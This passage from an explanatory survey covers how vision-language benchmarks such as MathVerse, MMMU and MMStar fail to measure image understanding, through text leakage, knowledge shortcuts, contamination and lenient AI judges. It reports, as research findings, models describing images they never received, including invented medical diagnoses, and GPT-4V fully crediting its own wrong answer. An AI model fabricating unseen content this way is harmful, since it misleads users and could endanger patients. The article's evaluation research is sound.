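| Text Lite to Vision Intensive | The implicit property disappears | Trouble seeing relationships such as parallel lines |
| Text Lite to Vision Dominant | The measurement moves into the image | Trouble reading a label or linking it to the right part |
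| Vision Dominant to Vision Only | The question moves into the image | Trouble reading printed text |

Vision Intensive and Vision Dominant differ in two ways, so a gap between their scores can't be attributed to either difference alone. MMMU-Pro also puts questions inside images.

### Launch results

All the launch results come from testmini, a random sample of 788 problems that keeps the proportions of the 12 subfields. Each problem has six versions, for a total of 4,728 items. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MathVerse* lists these as 3,940 items with images and a separate set of 788 Text Only items. The overall score is the mean score on the five versions with images.

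The table gives accuracy in per cent, based on final answers alone. Random choice scores 12.4% on every version.

| Test-taker | Text Dominant | Text Only | Text Lite | Vision Intensive | Vision Dominant | Vision Only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2 | 41.7 | 70.9 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4V | 54.7 | 48.7 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| MAVIS-7B | 41.4 | 38.6 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 14.6 | 27.5 |
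| Qwen-VL-Max | 30.7 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 21.4 | 25.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 26.3 | 27.3 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 23.5 |
| Math-LLaVA | 21.2 | 35.7 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 22.3 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 11.0 | 16.5 |

Removing the diagram lowered people's accuracy by 29.5 points, while removing the written description lowered it by only 0.3. GPT-4V showed the opposite pattern, losing 6.0 points without the diagram and 13.3 without the description. It apparently got much of its information about the figure from the text, as did MAVIS-7B, an open model trained on mathematical diagrams.

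The human scores come from ten college students, each of whom saw only one version. At least two of the six versions therefore had only one student, so a gap of a few points between versions may reflect differences between the students. The drop of nearly 30 points on Text Only is harder to explain that way. Text-only GPT-4 scored 46.5% on that version, higher than the students.

Math-LLaVA scored 14.5 points higher without the diagram. A model that ignored diagrams would score the same with and without them, so the image must have affected its answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models misread diagrams and so fail at problems they could otherwise solve. In one example, Gemini Pro was asked whether a curve has an inverse function. It correctly answered yes from the text alone, but when given the graph, it incorrectly described the curve as having the same height at x = 4 and x = −4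 and answered no. Alternatively, Math-LLaVA's training may have taught it to answer differently whenever there is an image.

Gemini Pro also did better without the diagram, but only by one point, or about eight problems. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues named two other examples, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, which gained more than five points on a score for reasoning steps. In plain accuracy, both models did worse without the diagram.

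Zhang and colleagues describe the loss from removing implicit properties as negligible for most models. GPT-4V lost 6.5 points, about as much as the 7.0 it lost when the measurements moved into the image. The average loss probably understates the effect on problems that had implicit properties, because the other problems don't change. Questions are only about three words shorter on average, at 18.8 words in Vision Intensive and 22.0 in Text Lite. People also lost 9.5 points when these properties were removed. Some students may have hesitated to assume that two lines were parallel just because they looked parallel.

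### Scoring the reasoning steps

MathVerse also has a score for reasoning steps, which can give partial credit when the final answer is wrong. First, the text-only GPT-4 reads the model's response and lists its key steps, including the final answer. It does not receive the question or the key, which should stop it from filling in its own solution. GPT-4V then receives the steps, question, diagram and key, and marks each step 1 or 0. For function problems, it also gets a written description of the graph, because it sometimes misread graphs. The total is

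score = 0.7 × (mean of the step marks) + 0.3 × (mark for the final answer)

The final answer counts twice, once as a step and once on its own. With six steps, its total weight is 0.3 + 0.7/6, or about 0.42.

In one example, two parallel lines, BC and ED, cut the sides of a triangle. The question gives AB = 16, BE = 20, AC = x − 3 and CD = x + 5, and asks for CD. GPT-4V marked Qwen-VL-Max's solution as follows:

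| Step | Mark |
|---|---|
| The parallel lines give a proportion | 1 |
| AB/BC = CD/DE | 0 |
| 16/(x − 3) = (x + 5)/20, so 16x + 80 = 20x − 60 | 0 |
| x = 35 | 0 |
| CD = 35 + 5 = 40 | 0 |
| The answer is 40 | 1 |

The mean step mark is 2/6, so the score is 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.53. A second example had four correct steps out of six but a wrong final answer, and it scored 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47, slightly less than the first example, which reached the right answer by luck.

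GPT-4V also missed a mistake in the first solution. The correct proportion is AB/BE = AC/CD, which leads to 16(x + 5) = 20(x − 3). Qwen-VL-Max started from the wrong proportion and cross-multiplied it wrongly, which happened to produce the right equation. GPT-4V described the calculation in that step as correct. It also gave no credit for the next two steps, although they follow from the equation, so Qwen-VL-Max lost several marks because of the early mistake.

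In a clearer failure, GPT-4V answered 12 metres to a problem whose listed answer is 9 metres. GPT-4V was also the judge, and it accepted every step and the final answer, for a full score of 1. Short responses can also gain from the rule. SPHINX-MoE got the full score on one question by giving only the correct letter, D, with no reasoning.

The step scores also changed between the preprint and the published paper. GPT-4V's step score on Vision Only fell from 50.3% to 43.9%, while its plain accuracy stayed at 31.6%. Qwen-VL-Max's gain without the diagram shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7, and InternLM-XComposer2's from 5.6 to 3.2. Whatever their cause, these changes are as large as the effects the preprint emphasised. A comparison with human markers, like the one Liu and colleagues ran for MMBench's answer extraction, would show how often the judge is wrong. Without such a comparison, the step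 marks are more useful for finding possible mistakes than for ranking models.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object in *MathFlow* that GPT introduces errors when it splits a response into steps. They instead have experts write the solution and split it up in advance. The model then attempts the problem several times, with more of the expert solution in the prompt each time. Its average result on these attempts makes up 80% of the score, and its unaided answer makes up 20%. This avoids GPT's splitting errors, but it measures how well a model can finish someone else's solution and no longer checks the model's own reasoning.

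EvalScope's *math verse* page describes a simpler procedure that measures final-answer accuracy on the 3,940 items with images and reports each version separately. A language model still checks whether answers match. EvalScope's MathVerse scores aren't comparable with the paper's step scores. GPT-4V's step score in the paper was 14 points higher than its accuracy.

### Other reasons for a falling score

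A lower score on Vision Only than on Text Dominant shows that a model does worse when more of the problem is in the image. It doesn't show that the model can't see the diagram, because the image also contains printed text that the model may have misread.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) turned MATH-500, a set of text-only problems, into images of the same words, without any diagrams. Four small open models did substantially worse on the images. They could transcribe most of the text (fidelity was between 82% and 96%), but one wrong symbol can ruin a problem. The gap remained with white text on black and with a square layout, so it did not depend on one way of printing the words.

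*VisTIRA* (2026) shows how to separate reading a problem from solving it. It gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-5 the same problems as text, as an image, as an image with a transcription, and as a transcription alone. Both models did better with the transcription alone than with the image alone. Adding the transcription to the image helped the smaller model a lot and GPT-5 only a little. In a sample of 300 problems, those the smaller model solved only with the transcription averaged 87 tokens, compared with 61 for those it solved either way. Much of a small model's drop on Vision Only could therefore come from trouble reading long questions. Running the same control on MathVerse would measure how much.

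Reading the text in an image is not always the main obstacle. *GSM8K-V* (2025) turned school word problems into pictures of scenes, with the quantities shown as objects and actions. Models solved nearly all the problems as text but far fewer as pictures. Accuracy was extremely low with text extracted from the pictures, because it left out most of the necessary information. Captions helped, but accuracy remained far below that with the original wording. GPT-4o scored between 27% and 30% in all three picture styles, so drawing style doesn't explain the drop.

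The way an image was captured can also affect scores. Hugging Face's *MathVision bucket* describes a test in which people photographed problems from another benchmark, MATH-Vision, on paper and screens, at different angles and in different light. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 63.8% to 49.0%, while o4-mini's rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.2%. The problems and diagrams were the same, so presentation alone can cause a fall of this size and change which model scores higher.

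In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues note that the descriptive sentences also give context to the person solving the problem. Without these sentences, a model may see the diameters and still do worse because nothing in the text points them out.

### Later uses of the six versions

Researchers still use the MathVerse versions to find out where a model gets its information. *SpatialMath* (2026) uses them to test small models. *SimpleOCR* (2026) trains models on questions printed inside images and uses MathVerse to check for reliance on text.

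Chen and colleagues built FlowVerse, a set of 2,000 exam problems in Chinese and English, with six versions of each. They added another kind of information, the intermediate conclusions a solver must reach before the answer. The table shows final-answer accuracy in per cent.

| FlowVerse version | GPT-4V | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information as text, no diagram | 61.4 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
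| All information as text, with diagram | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.1 |
| Description removed | 55.0 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Description removed, conditions moved into the image | 46.3 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
| Description removed, conditions and intermediate conclusions moved into the image | 36.7 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| Description and intermediate conclusions removed | 30.3 | 37.1 | 44.7 |

All three models did slightly better without the diagram when the text contained all the necessary information. This is weak evidence of poor vision, since the diagram then has little to add. Moving the conditions and conclusions into the image is a better test. It lowered GPT-4V's score by 18.3 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 6.2 and GPT-5's by 9.2, which suggests that the newer models are much better at reading this information from an image.

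GPT-5's largest drop, 22.0 points, came when Chen and colleagues removed the intermediate conclusions entirely. The model then had to deduce them from the diagram and the remaining text, so the drop can't be attributed to vision alone.

Newer models have also passed the students on MathVerse. Wizwand's *Mathematical Visual Question Answering on MathVerse Vision-Only (testmini)* leaderboard lists Gemini 3 Flash at 87.5%, compared with 66.7% for the students and 31.6% for GPT-4V when MathVerse launched. A model with that score can read most of the printed questions and get enough from the diagrams to solve them.

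*Draw2Think* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rebuild each figure in GeoGebra, geometry software that draws exact diagrams and measures them, and the model reached 91%. On one MathVista problem, the model calculated an angle as 105 degrees without the software, but measured the correct 75 degrees after building the figure. The model could have improved by measuring instead of deducing, even if it sees the original diagram no better.

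## How models answer without seeing the image

On MathVerse, GPT-4V lost only six points when Zhang and colleagues removed the diagram but kept the full text, because the text described much of the figure. Many questions in other benchmarks contain no such description, and models still answer them correctly without the image. A question's visual dependence is how much a test-taker needs its image to answer correctly. Questions with low visual dependence can raise a model's score on a test of image understanding even if the model doesn't use the image.

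### Judging and measuring visual dependence

People can judge whether a question needs its image by reading it. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan did this for 541 middle-school mathematics items with figures. They counted a figure as required if the text alone did not lead to a unique solution without added assumptions, and found that 376 items (69.5%) required their figures. A second rater labelled 153 of the items and agreed with the first label for 88.2% of them, so the label is partly a matter of judgement.

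Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define a related quantity mathematically, as the information that the image adds once the question is known:

information from the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is the uncertainty about the answer A, given either the question Q alone or both the question and the image V. If the text leaves four options equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and an image that settles the answer adds 2 bits of information. If the text makes one option 94% likely and each of the others 2% likely, the uncertainty is about 0.42 bits, and the image can't add more than that.

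Nobody knows these probabilities for a real benchmark, so testers usually run a model without the images and report its text-only accuracy. That accuracy depends on the model as well as on the items. For example, a historian may be able to answer a question about a cartoon from the text alone, while someone else may need to see the cartoon.

### Three routes to a right answer

A model takes a knowledge shortcut when it answers from facts learned in training instead of from the image. One MMMU question shows a political cartoon and asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, which the standing figure represents. The options are western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. *MMMU-Pro* reports that Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, recalled that the Grange was a farmers' organisation and chose the farmers. The question names the Grange, so a model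 doesn't have to recognise it in the cartoon.

Text leakage is wording in the question or options that gives the answer away. Another MMMU item asks for the labels of the five stages of infection by a bacteriophage, a virus that attacks bacteria. The options assign the stages to the letters A to E in the figure:

| Option | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Attachment | Penetration | Biosynthesis | Maturation | Lysis |
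| (B) | Penetration | Attachment | Biosynthesis | Maturation | Lysis |
| (C) | Biosynthesis | Penetration | Attachment | Maturation | Lysis |
| (D) | Attachment | Maturation | Biosynthesis | Penetration | Lysis |

Llama-3-70B replied that it could not see the image and correctly chose option (A) as the standard sequence. It used some biology, but a test-taker who had never heard of a bacteriophage could find the answer from the options alone. Each wrong option is the right one with two stages swapped, so (A) is the only option that is a single swap away from all the others. Answering would require the figure if its letters did not follow the order of infection.

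A model can also learn patterns across a test's questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports strong patterns in two benchmarks that generate questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of indoor videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. CV-Bench includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one. No single question reveals such a pattern, so a model has to learn it from other questions or from training data made in the same way.

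As on MMBench, a right answer without the image doesn't show which of these methods the model used or whether it had memorised the item.

### Text-only accuracy on MMMU since 2023

When Yue and colleagues released MMMU in 2023, text-only GPT-4 scored 34.9% on the validation set. Brown and colleagues later gave GPT-4o the set's 847 multiple-choice questions without their images, and it answered 52.3% correctly. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 51.2% across five lighter models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest system that Lee and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 63.6%.

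Some of the rise in these scores since 2023 may come from changes in method. In the 2023 result, random picks replaced any refusals by GPT-4, which may have lowered its score. Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong and limited GPT-4o to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. Yuan and colleagues sampled eight replies per item and averaged the scores of five models, so the best model probably scored above the 51.2% average.

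Brown and colleagues avoided most of these differences by comparing models within one family, LLaVA-OneVision, with language models of three sizes. On MMMU, text-only accuracy rose with the size of the language model, and moving to a larger language model added more points than providing the images did. On VSI-Bench, text-only scores stayed flat as the language model grew, and the gains came from visual input.

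MMMU's questions stay the same, but each new generation of models can recall more of the facts they require, so the images make less difference to the score. In 2023, GPT-4V scored 21.9 points more with the images than GPT-4 did without them. In 2026, Lee and colleagues' system gained 7.8 points from the images. Better recall may not explain the whole drop, because that system may also use images less well than other recent models.

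How well models answer without the images also varies among benchmarks in other languages. *KMMMU* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's score on a Korean counterpart of MMMU fell from 45.15% to 20.43% without the images. *VMMU* (2025) reports that models averaged 51.47% on Vietnamese exam questions without the images, and attributes this mainly to subject knowledge and eliminating options. A low text-only score is weak evidence that the questions require the images, because the model may not know the material yet. Gemini 3 Flash got fewer than half of the Korean questions right even with the images.

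Careful design can lower text-only accuracy. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* tested the questions for its Polish benchmark on models without the images, then rewrote or removed those the models could answer. On the finished test, removing the images lowered the accuracy of six leading configurations by 32 to 48 points. But the same models still answered 40% to 56% of the multiple-choice items correctly from the image and options alone, although circular evaluation makes it very unlikely that a model succeeds by guessing. The options can therefore give too much away even when a question requires its image.

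### Training a model on the test's own text

A text-only run measures what a model can already do. To find out what a model could learn from a benchmark's wording, Brown and colleagues split each test into five parts and trained Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions, options and answers in four of them. They then scored it on the fifth and repeated the process until every part had been held out once. The model never trained on the questions it was scored on, so any gain had to come from something the questions have in common.

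For multiple-choice items, the score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical items, it reflects how close the answer is to the correct one. The changes in the table come from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
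| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

On VSI-Bench, the model started near chance on the multiple-choice questions and then improved a lot, so an ordinary text-only run would have missed the weakness. Some of the gain might have come from different questions about the same scene, but it was still 17.0 points when the researchers kept all the questions about a scene in one part of the data.

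A model can learn the same patterns from ordinary training, without access to the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them. The similar gains suggest that little of the improvement came from better spatial understanding.

Training on MMMU's text barely improved accuracy, yet GPT-4o could answer about half of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models answer MMMU questions without images mostly by using knowledge from earlier training. Accuracy without images also rises with the size of the language model, which supports their conclusion.

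The result doesn't rule out learnable patterns in MMMU. When scored by the share of questions answered correctly instead of by probability, the model gained 5.4 points from training. In each round, it trained on fewer than 700 MMMU questions spread over 30 subjects, compared with about 4,100 questions for VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues describe a small gain as only a lower bound, since a stronger model might find more patterns.

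### The mirage study

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed images without telling the models. They define a mirage as a model describing, without any sign of doubt, an image it never received. To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as reading a licence plate or identifying the tissue on a microscope slide, and attached no images. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

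When given no image, the models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described imaginary ones more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. For the same missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Models did this less often in the companies' own chat interfaces, unless the prompt said there was an attachment.

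The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, to imitate the information that interfaces for such models supply when an image is present. Diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, were more common in the model's replies than normal findings and refusals combined.

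For the benchmark tests, Asadi and colleagues kept the original prompts and left out the images. The MMMU-Pro prompt told the model to answer from the provided images and that it must select exactly one answer. They call the result of this comparison the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images across six benchmarks, three of them medical. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were at the high end.

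The researchers then compared silent removal with explicit guessing, in which they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess and a reason. GPT-5.1 was less accurate with explicit guessing than under silent removal on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did better under silent removal in 23 subjects and worse in five, with two ties. If the two conditions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

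Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, and that it then draws on hidden patterns in the test. The difference in accuracy is real, but its cause is uncertain, because the guessing prompt told the model that the image was missing and also invited a quick guess and asked for a justification. Asking GPT-5.1 to reason as carefully as possible from the text would separate these explanations better. Whatever the cause, benchmark makers who ask models to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image will probably miss some.

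The researchers also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without any X-rays. On the private test set, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the result on VSI-Bench, this exposes a weakness in the benchmark, because a model can score well by learning patterns in the text. It doesn't show that the leading models used those patterns, since they had not had this training.

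### Testing the mirage argument

Asadi and colleagues argue that models keep most of their accuracy without images, so the non-visual part of their scores is larger than the visual part, and that high scores don't reliably show visual understanding. The study attracted wide attention, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "damning" in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. Some steps of the argument are stronger than others.

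The mirage score ignores lucky guesses. A model that picked at random without the images would score about 25% on a four-option test. If it scored 75% with them, its mirage score would be 33%, although it had learned nothing from the text. Using chance-corrected accuracies removes this effect, and their ratio simplifies to:

share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

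The study used the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 items. The table compares the two measures, with chance at 25%.

| Model | Right without images | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 829 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 858 | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 772 | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

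The correction weakens the finding but doesn't remove it. Random guessing would give about 430 right answers. All three models got far more, even though MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models of 2024 could answer.

The claim that models earn more of their score without images than images add depends much more on the score from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues report that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy that images added. But a model that guessed at random without images on a four-option test would score 25%, and if it scored 49% with images, it would also meet this condition because the images added only 24 points. On the yes-or-no questions of VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, guessing alone earns 50% and images can add at most another 50 points.

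On MMMU-Pro, the claim fails for two of the three models after subtracting the chance score, because they gained more from the images than from the text alone. GPT-5.1 scored 22.9 points above chance without the images and gained another 28.1 with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19.6 points above chance without the images and gained another 36.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from the text, scoring 24.6 points above chance without the images and gaining another 18.4 with them.

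Chance can also inflate counts of items that seem not to need their images. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers selected items that need their images. On 303 of its 1,500 items, or 20.2%, the same number of models were right with and without the image. Chance could account for most of these ties, because when the researchers shuffled the image-free results among the items at random, they still found ties on 17.0% of items on average. Only the remaining 3.2 percentage points need another explanation. Of the 303 items, all three models were wrong both times on 164 and right both times on only 26.

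Answering without an image also doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues' data show that the models do use images. On the 428 MMMU-Pro items that none of the three answered correctly without images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. Some items may be in this group because of bad luck in the image-free run, but that can't explain scores so far above 25%. The researchers write, "We do not claim that models never use images".

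A model can write a fluent, detailed description of an image it was never given, so its explanation is weak evidence that it used an image, even when the answer is right.

### When models decline to answer

Croteau and Heffernan found almost the opposite behaviour. They tested six models on the 376 mathematics items that require their figures, giving each model every item three times with the figure and three times without it. Without the figure, the models declined to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts and answered correctly in at most 2.7%. When the figure was included, they solved between 34.0% and 57.7% of the items in at least two of three attempts.

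Differences between models can't fully explain the contrast with MMMU. Croteau and Heffernan used the same release of GPT-4o as Brown and colleagues. It declined to answer in 96.8% of attempts on the mathematics items, yet it answered about half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images. The mathematics items had no answer options, and people had checked that they couldn't be solved from the text alone. The required response format also included a field for marking the problem as unsolvable, which made it explicit that declining was possible. By contrast, Asadi and colleagues' prompt required a choice.

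Models also differ in how often they answer under the same procedure. In Degtiarev and colleagues' image-free run, Ristretto-3B gave no usable answer to 1.1% of questions, InternVL3-8B to 20.5% and GPT-5-nano to 67.5%. A model that often declines to answer can therefore appear to depend more on images than a model with the same knowledge that guesses. Text-only accuracy is easier to interpret when reported with the refusal rate and how refusals are scored.

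Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation for why models tend not to decline to answer. Models learn by predicting the right answer to questions with images. If the text already makes the answer likely, ignoring the image raises the training loss very little, and at most by the information from the image defined earlier. Ordinary training data also contain few or no examples with a missing or unrelated image, so the model doesn't learn how to respond to one. It may then answer as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question.

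To test a remedy, the researchers trained models on each question four times: with its own image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. In the last three cases, the correct response was to decline. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. In four runs with one model, the training also led it to decline 3.5–25.0% of questions that came with the right image.

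### Whether mirages have one cause

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) reply that the mirage study groups two kinds of behaviour together. In the first, the model answers from expectations about the text. In the second, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Rewriting leaky questions would help with the first but might do nothing for the second.

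To look for evidence, the researchers built simple classifiers from the internal activity of two open models while the models answered with the image present. The classifiers were trained to identify answers that resembled those the model gave without the image. On pairs of reworded questions about the same image, they were right 72% to 75% of the time on VQA-RAD and 58% to 65% on MMMU-Pro. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on both. VQA-RAD's short questions contain few clues, so the researchers suggest that false images are more common there.

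Ben-Levi and colleagues called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. An answer could also get this label if the model already knew it and checked it against the image, so the label doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. The researchers present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and leave testing the causes to later work.

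### Questions that need only one of several images

Testing a model without any images can't identify items that it could answer using only some of them. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,688 multi-image items from 19 benchmarks and found that 3.0% could be answered from the question alone and another 21.2% with a single image. The items in this second group don't test whether a model can combine images, even though they can't be answered from text alone.

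To measure the effect on models, the researchers turned all but one image grey and compared the result with both the text-only score and the full score:

share recovered = (accuracy with one image − text-only accuracy) / (accuracy with all images − text-only accuracy)

This measure uses text-only accuracy as its baseline, so points earned by guessing or knowledge don't count as visual success. Among 23 open models, the median share was 78% on items the researchers had rejected because the text or a single image was enough to answer them, and 18% on items that need more than one image.

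Models relied on single images even for questions that need several. On these questions, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers from three models matched an answer the same model had given from one image. Wrong options picked at random would have matched about half the time. The same test would be useful for the eight BLINK tasks with several images. A low text-only score on those tasks shows that a model needs some visual information, but not that it compares the images.

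## Test items in the training data

Some of the questions that models answer without images may have been in their training data. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can raise scores with images as well as without them, so a text-only run can't measure all of its effect.

### What can leak, and how it raises a score

The most damaging leak is the full item with its answer, because the model can then recall the answer instead of working it out. In *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024), Song, Lai and colleagues trained the small open model LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without 1,340 test items from ScienceQA. Adding the items raised its score on that test from 61.4% to between 69.4% and 71.5%, depending on where in the training data they appeared. If the question and answer leak without the image, a language model can still memorise them as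 text.

A question's text alone gives the model no answer to recall. The text can still help if the answer appears elsewhere in the training data, as it may for MMMU's textbook questions.

An image alone usually helps less, unless its caption answers the question. In the market stall example from the first section, a caption reading "fruit for sale" wouldn't give the price of pears, but a transcription of the chalkboard would.

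A model may also have trained on other items from the dataset that supplied the test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) counts this overlap as contamination, along with near-duplicates. The model has practised the test's topics, format and typical answers without seeing its questions. When Song and colleagues added 2,000 ScienceQA training items instead of test items, the test score rose by 2.9 points. Such training is often legitimate, but it gives the model an advantage over one that is new to the format.

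### Multimodal gain and multimodal leakage

The first broad measurement came from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, which covered 22 language models and 16 vision-language models. Its six benchmarks included MMMU, MMBench and MathVista. The researchers ran each vision-language model with and without the images, then gave the text to the language model it was built on. They defined two measures:

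multimodal gain = accuracy with images − accuracy without images

multimodal leakage = max(0, accuracy without images − accuracy of the underlying language model)

If training on images and text makes a model better at answering without images, the model may have memorised test items during that training. The table shows the calculation for two models on MMMU's validation set, where random choice scores 22.1% in the paper. The last row gives leakage recalculated from the language models' scores with two worked examples in the prompt.

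| MMMU validation set | Sphinx-X-MoE | Monkey-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| Accuracy without images | 43.6% | 32.4% |
| Underlying language model, no examples | 25.7% | 19.8% |
| Underlying language model, two examples | 35.1% | 30.6% |
| Multimodal gain | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Multimodal leakage, as published | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| Multimodal leakage, two examples | 8.5 | 1.8 |

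Sphinx-X-MoE had the highest published leakage on MMMU, and the images added almost nothing to its score. But the leakage figure depends heavily on how the underlying language model responds to the questions. Monkey-Chat's language model scored below chance without examples, probably because it refused some questions or gave unusable replies. Giving the model two examples reduces refusals and removes most of Monkey-Chat's apparent leakage. The examples may also help in other ways, so the recalculated values are not exact either.

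The leakage measure can also miss contamination. If the underlying language model has already memorised an item, the subtraction cancels it out. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, found another way contamination can be missed when they deliberately trained models on test items. One LLaVA model's accuracy with images rose from 37.8% to 50.7%, while its accuracy without them fell from 19.4% to 8.7%. The model had apparently learned to associate the answers with the images, so the leak did not raise its text-only score.

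### MMStar

Park and colleagues ran that test on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice items. The researchers who proposed the two measures had built MMStar to reduce both leakage and the number of items that can be answered without the image. Those researchers started with 22,401 items from six benchmarks, including MMMU, MMBench and MathVista. They gave every item, without its image, to eight language models and kept the 11,607 that at most two models got right. Three experts then checked that items needed their images and chose 250 for each of six abilities, from coarse perception to mathematics.

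Text-only models scored at most 26.4% on the finished set, close to the 24.6% for random choice. The best vision-language model, GPT-4V with high-resolution images, scored 57.1%. Average leakage on the set was 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 on MathVista, 4.9 on MMMU and 8.9 on MMBench.

The filter targets items that language models can answer from the text alone, whether from memory or from knowledge. It can't detect answers that a model recalls only when it sees the picture. MMStar's items also come from public benchmarks, so a model may have trained on them as part of those benchmarks.

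### How exposed the five benchmarks are

Most of MathVista's items come from public datasets of the kind developers often use to train models. InternLM-XComposer2 had the highest leakage on MathVista, at 10.5 points. It scored 29.4% without images, only 3.1 points above guessing frequent answers, so familiarity with the sources' usual answers could explain much of the leakage even if the model had memorised no items. The PaperQA questions, which were new in 2023, may also be in the training data of later models.

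MMBench has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because developers have also trained models on two of its sources. Song and colleagues list ScienceQA in the fine-tuning data of the InternVL2 models and COCO captions in the training data of Qwen-VL-Chat. On the original MMBench, InternLM-XComposer2's leakage was 17.3 points, and it was still 14.8 when its language model was given two examples. Refusals therefore explain little of this gap, although better general knowledge could explain some of it.

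A model trained on BLINK's source datasets could have seen some of the benchmark's answers, such as the depth judgements in Depth in the Wild, but not as multiple-choice questions with circles drawn on the image. The models tested at BLINK's launch scored near chance on many tasks, which suggests that any such exposure helped them little.

MathVerse presents each problem in six versions, which normally share an answer. A model that memorised one of the problems MathVerse took from public geometry datasets could therefore answer several versions of it. Such contamination would shrink the score gaps between versions and make the model look less dependent on the text than it is.

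Yue and colleagues released the previously secret answers to MMMU's 10,500 test questions on 12 February 2026, according to a copy of the dataset card. The MMMU repository also provides explanations, and testers can now mark answers on their own computers. A model whose training data ended before that date can't have learned from this release, though it may have trained on the questions' original sources. Models with later training data could have learned from the released answers.

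Test questions can leak even when the answer key is kept secret. *TRUCE* (2024) describes indirect leakage, which can occur when researchers test a model through a company's interface and the company's policy allows it to train on those conversations. The company then has the questions and images, but not the answer key.

### Reordering options and masking words

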